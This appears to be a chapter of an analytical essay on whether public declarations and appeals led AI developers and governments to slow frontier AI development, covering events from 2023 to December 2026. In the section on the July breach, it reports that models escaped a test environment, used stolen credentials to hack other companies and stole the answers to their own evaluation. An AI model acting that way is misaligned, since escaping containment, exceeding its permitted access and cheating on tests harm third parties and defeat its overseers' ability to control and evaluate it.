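This kind of forgetting can make appeals seem much more successful than they were. Suppose scientists made twenty appeals, four of which worked, and people remember 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. They would remember three or four successes and about three failures, and would conclude that roughly half of all appeals work, when only one in five did.

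Even the success was limited. The biologists gave up a few types of experiment for about seven months, and the hazards they feared never appeared. Grace thinks it is unclear whether biologists so eager to get back to work would have halted a large part of their field if the danger had looked serious but the evidence had stayed ambiguous.

Publicity does not explain why some appeals worked and others didn't. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto was at least as public as the Berg letter, and He Jiankui knew what the 2015 summit had said. It seems to have mattered more that Berg wrote to the people who would do the experiments, that they could tell which experiments he meant, and that they could not profit from cheating in secret. All three conditions held in 1974, so we can't tell which of them the pause needed. The last would be the hardest to reproduce among AI companies, which can make money from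 a model without showing anyone how they trained it.

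## What companies and governments did after the AI declarations

The AI declarations have mostly changed what people say, whereas biologists who read Paul Berg's 1974 letter stopped doing certain experiments. Governments also adopted new policies, though few of these restrained anyone. Developers occasionally held back a model, which is the only one of these responses that counts as slowing in the two-developer game.

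### The pause that did not happen

By September 2023, when the six months requested in that year's pause letter ended, no frontier developer had paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he said this to correct a claim in an early version of the letter, not to agree to a pause. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July, Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI.

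Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the letter, told the Guardian in September that he had never expected the companies to stop. He said many corporate leaders had told him privately they wanted a pause but felt trapped in a race. If the leaders meant it, the first payoff table describes their situation, and the letter failed to raise their confidence in each other above two-thirds. But private remarks to a campaigner committed them to nothing, so they may not have meant it.

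Governments' public statements changed faster. In May the *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories included three chief executives, brought a warning of extinction to politicians' attention. A week later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. The statement may well have helped, but Sunak had already discussed existential threats with the same three executives six days before it appeared.

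At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not agree on any limit to development. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, and several companies agreed to let governments test theirs before release. China did not join this arrangement.

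Six months later in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, made a stronger promise. Each would set thresholds for severe risk and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. But each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had crossed one.

The governments' agreement was already weakening by early 2025. On the day he took office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order that developers report their largest training runs. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". What governments had learned at Bletchley about each other's concern applied to particular officials, many of whom voters had since replaced.

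### Scientists from China and the West

Some scientists tried to reach both governments at once. Chinese and Western researchers wrote joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, were among those who signed the Beijing statement of March 2024. The signatories proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval.

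In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither rival had to give up anything it was known to be building. Neither government adopted the scientists' red line on AI self-improvement, which would have restrained their own companies. The idea of restricting self-improvement returned in 2026 as a proposed speed limit.

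### Ninety-nine senators

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a multi-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Shortly before the vote, the moratorium had looked likely to survive in some form, so some people who worry about AI risk took the result as a sign that senators had discovered how many colleagues privately shared their doubts about the industry.

This is partly right. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors had publicly opposed the moratorium, so a senator who disliked it could see that others did too. But the 99 included Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium and presumably had not been hiding an objection to it. Once a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed and the moratorium was certain to fail, nobody gained much by voting for it. As in Granovetter's model, the votes of the last people to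 join the majority are weak evidence of their own opinions.

Some of the senators who did object wanted to protect children or musicians, and others wanted to protect states' rights, so the vote was poor evidence of concern about catastrophe. It also did not end federal efforts against state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court.

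The *Statement on Superintelligence* came out between the vote and that order, and no government adopted the prohibition its signatories wanted. Eleven months later, Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He argued that AI developers themselves admit the danger, which at least shows that politicians can use their statements against them.

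### A breach and a statement, one week apart

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development and planned to help build the systems for it. A day earlier, OpenAI had taken a different position, arguing that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. Any effect of the July statement has to be measured against these earlier positions.

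On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. According to Nolan, two models, one newly released and one an internal research system, escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test they were sitting. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. Axios reported that the agents also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs.

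Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and the company shut down and encrypted the research model. The pause is one of the clearest examples of a developer holding back, and an accident caused it. The breach also tested the kind of promise companies had made in Seoul. Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode may have reached the level OpenAI's policy calls "critical", at which the company had pledged to halt development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm whether the episode had reached that level.

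*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after the disclosure. Its organisers had probably started earlier, since by the first day they had agreed the wording with OpenAI and collected more than a thousand names. But the breach must have made signing easier. The next day, Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. OpenAI and Anthropic could both endorse the statement without changing their positions much, because Anthropic had wanted tools for slowing down since June, and OpenAI, which wanted governments to decide, was now asking a government for help.

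Meanwhile, the Trump administration was restricting models, though no declaration had prompted it to. Nolan recounts that in the two months before the statement, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6 and release it in restricted tiers. Officials were worried about what these models could do. Their rules were opaque and changed quickly, but for a few weeks they limited the release of frontier models more than any open letter had.

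### A researcher resigns

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Fortune reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

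Coxon had given up money to make his warning, which people who sign letters usually don't do. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares in the company would have vested. Someone who only wanted to advertise the company's products would hardly have done that. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a direct competitor, but he had accused both companies.

Coxon revealed less than the headlines suggested. He had spent only four months at Anthropic and said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried about what pressure to race would do later. He also thought the people around him sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing on. If he was right, some of the developers' doubt about each other was mistaken and better information might correct it, as the need premise requires.

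### Nine hours on 12 September

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the Saturday after Coxon's resignation. Berkowitz timed the replies.

| Time (US East Coast) | Who | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Amodei (Anthropic) | Published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress |
| 11:00 | Musk (SpaceXAI) | Wrote that "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 | Altman (OpenAI) | Agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" |
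| 19:00 | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Called the direction correct and said the details needed work |

Musk's reply surprised people most. He had signed the 2023 pause letter, but had not behaved since then like someone who wanted to slow AI down. Berkowitz overlooked that signature when he wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown.

This exchange worked better as publicity than any of the declarations. Each of the four men spoke publicly for a company, or nearly did, and the three who replied showed that they had read the same text. By Saturday evening, each could be nearly certain that the others had seen his statement.

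The four company leaders made few specific commitments. Amodei committed Anthropic to one step, giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Huamani and Chan reported that Altman called this a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis committed to nothing specific. Berkowitz wondered whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei wrote that pacing means only taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training. He also thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could have learned much about safety from the weak models of that time.

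On the same day, Fortune published an interview in which Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. This looked like a sacrifice, but by the end of the month the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it was not giving up growth.

### Washington says no, and Beijing says little

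Late that night, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to begin pacing without waiting for the government if they believed in it. If they did not do so, he said, people would know that their support for pacing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

The dare was a useful test of sincerity but not entirely fair, because Anthropic or OpenAI would risk falling behind if it slowed down alone and breaking competition law if they agreed to slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the idea. Within a week of the essay, consumers had sued four companies over the supposed agreement. Their complaint claimed that a slowdown could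 harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman had said that OpenAI did not need an exemption before working on safety, which is true of testing its own models but doubtful for a joint limit on development speed.

Trump rejected a slowdown. On 29 September he said he would "never stifle" a technology he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and he described the race with China as having a winner and a loser. If he sees the race that way, his payoffs resemble those in the second table, and learning that four chief executives are worried gives him no reason to change course.

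China had no comparable moment. Berkowitz wrote the next day that nobody there seemed to feel they had better stop. A Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's June proposal suggests one reason. It acknowledges that a pause would need both countries, but describes the proposal as part of a long-term Anthropic strategy that also included defence work and policy advocacy. This is one academic reading from before September, not the view of the government or of Chinese developers. Still, it shows that a text meant to reassure a rival can look to that rival like a strategic move.

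During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. A few days later, Trump turned down further cooperation, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He said the United States was ahead, so "why would I want to do anything?"

Amodei had hoped for more than a hotline. He ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as building biological weapons, followed by joint standards for testing models before release. The hardest was a limit on how fast AI could improve itself. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, much as Cold War limits on missiles left each side able to deter the other. By December neither government had publicly adopted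 such a limit.

### The White House accord

On the day he promised not to stifle AI, Trump also signed an AI safety agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the new name for the whole field, although signatories of the 2025 declaration had used it for the specific technology they wanted to prohibit.

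Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team that checks those controls.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too.
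4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to keep their models from hacking into systems, clearly a response to the summer's incidents, and to meet regularly to work out common standards. The meetings could matter because talking several times a year about how they test models gives rivals more chances to correct mistaken beliefs about each other than reading one another's essays does.

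But the signatories set no limit on development, and nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. Signing was therefore close to cheap talk, and should barely change A's estimate of B.

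Reactions to the accord were mixed. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, thought it balanced innovation and regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation because the public bears the consequences of a race. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

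OpenAI's behaviour that week was hard to interpret. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the next day Altman said on television that the company was pacing itself, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Within hours OpenAI had presented a large range of new products meant to make AI more capable and independent. Basu adds that a New York Times report published during Altman's speech revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began hacking. The halted rollout is still some evidence that OpenAI was willing to slow down, because it set the company back immediately and no rival had agreed to do the same. But a faulty model can hurt the company that releases it, so a developer may hold one back without any interest in a wider slowdown.

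### What existed by December

| Aim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | At work since October |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Agreements signed in November, with narrower access |
| A common limit on the speed of development | Proposed, not adopted |
| An antitrust exemption for pacing | Dismissed by the administration |
| Coordination with China | A channel for incidents |

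Embedded evaluators are the most concrete result. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. Anthropic was also using SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had broken into. Anthropic wanted evaluators who own no shares in the companies they examine. Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, cautioned in EconoTimes that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

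METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of its first publications, showed that an outsider with access can disagree with the company it evaluates. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers learned this on 5 November, nearly four months later. In the repeated game, where each round lasts two months, a two-round delay raised the confidence threshold from 22% to 44%. Evaluators who publish this slowly would help a pacing agreement, but less than the fastest monitoring could.

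Limits on the speed of AI development were still only a proposal. In his second essay, published at the end of November, Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development more generally. He again rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. Anthropic was the only company taking such steps, and it was unclear whether others would follow.

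In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that federal law should not stop states from going further and should leave companies liable for harm. He objected mainly to Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy, in which the company leads the field and rivals copy its safety practices. He argued that rivals also copy its speed, and he considered even the industry's best practices badly inadequate.

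The companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by the middle of the month OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Alibaba, in China, had released Qwen4-Max.

Do these releases show that the September endorsements were empty? By Amodei's definition they do not, since a company that is pacing still trains and releases models, and some of the work on these models must have started before September. That is also the trouble with the definition, because it gives rivals very little to check. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is pacing. A company that is pacing would release a new model in November with probability 70%, say, and one that is racing with probability 95%. When B releases one, A's confidence falls to

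(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 63%

This is below two-thirds, so even an honest release could lead A to race. An agreed limit, such as a cap on computing power per training run, would let A tell an honest release from a breach.

### Why the companies agreed in September

In July 2026, employees signed a joint statement, and six weeks later their leaders said the same thing. People who believe in common knowledge can argue that the leaders felt able to speak because everyone had seen how many people shared the concern. But several other things happened in those six weeks that could also have influenced the leaders.

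| Possible cause | Date | Distance from the essay | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure of the breach | 21 July | 53 days before | Why the leaders waited so long |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July | 46 days before | Anthropic's position in June |
| Coxon's resignation | 8 September | 4 days before | What Altman was already saying in July |
| Midterm elections | 3 November | 52 days after | Why the work continued afterwards |

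The security incidents are the explanation with the best direct evidence. Amodei said he wrote the essay because of the breach and faster progress, and Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own, and Infosecurity Magazine reported another at Anthropic on 10 September. These further incidents make the delay after July less puzzling. But people do not always know or state their real reasons, and a competitor's security failure is a convenient reason for a chief executive to give.

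The July statement's influence was visible in September, mainly in the word "pacing" and the link to the statement in Amodei's essay. It is less clear that the statement changed anyone's mind. Amodei had signed it himself, and Altman was talking about pacing within a day of its publication, so soon after the breach that we can't separate the statement's effect from the breach's.

The statement may also have worked by putting pressure on companies from inside, rather than by helping them coordinate with each other. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. Hundreds of signatures could put the same pressure on an employer that wants to keep its staff. Mowshowitz cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they don't care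 about. In either case, an employer would be responding to its own workforce and would not need to know anything new about its rivals' intentions.

Coxon's resignation probably brought forward an announcement that Anthropic was already considering. Huamani and Chan describe the executives' consensus as coming after the resignation, and Amodei's essay followed within the week. Four days is enough time to write 3,800 words, but it is a short time to decide to give outsiders desks, laptops and access to internal systems.

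The elections gave all of the companies a reason to act together. Legislators had started to think that restricting AI could win votes, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. But OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators on 16 November, after the 3 November elections, and Amodei asked for a stricter law two weeks later. This counts against the most cynical explanation, that the companies acted only because of the elections, though they still had a political motive because the new Congress could also regulate them.

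The most likely explanation combines these causes: the breach and the rapid progress made the leaders more worried, the July statement gave them a name for a response that their own staff supported, and the resignation and the elections made that September a good time to speak. If so, the statement helped, but the agreement might well have happened without it.

Dated internal documents could distinguish between the explanations much better than further arguments about timing. If Anthropic was already drafting its plan for evaluators between 21 and 28 July, the breach mattered more than the statement. If the first draft dates from August and refers to the signatures, the statement is a more likely cause. A draft begun after 8 September would suggest that Coxon was the cause. Some of these documents may eventually become public, because plaintiffs in an American antitrust case can demand internal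 emails if a judge lets the case proceed.

The same emails might show whether the four leaders had spoken to one another before 12 September. If they had already agreed privately, the posts only announced it. If Musk, Altman and Hassabis had not known what Amodei would write, and each acted because he could see the others acting, then common knowledge helped them coordinate as the organisers of the declarations had hoped, although it came from an essay and three short replies.
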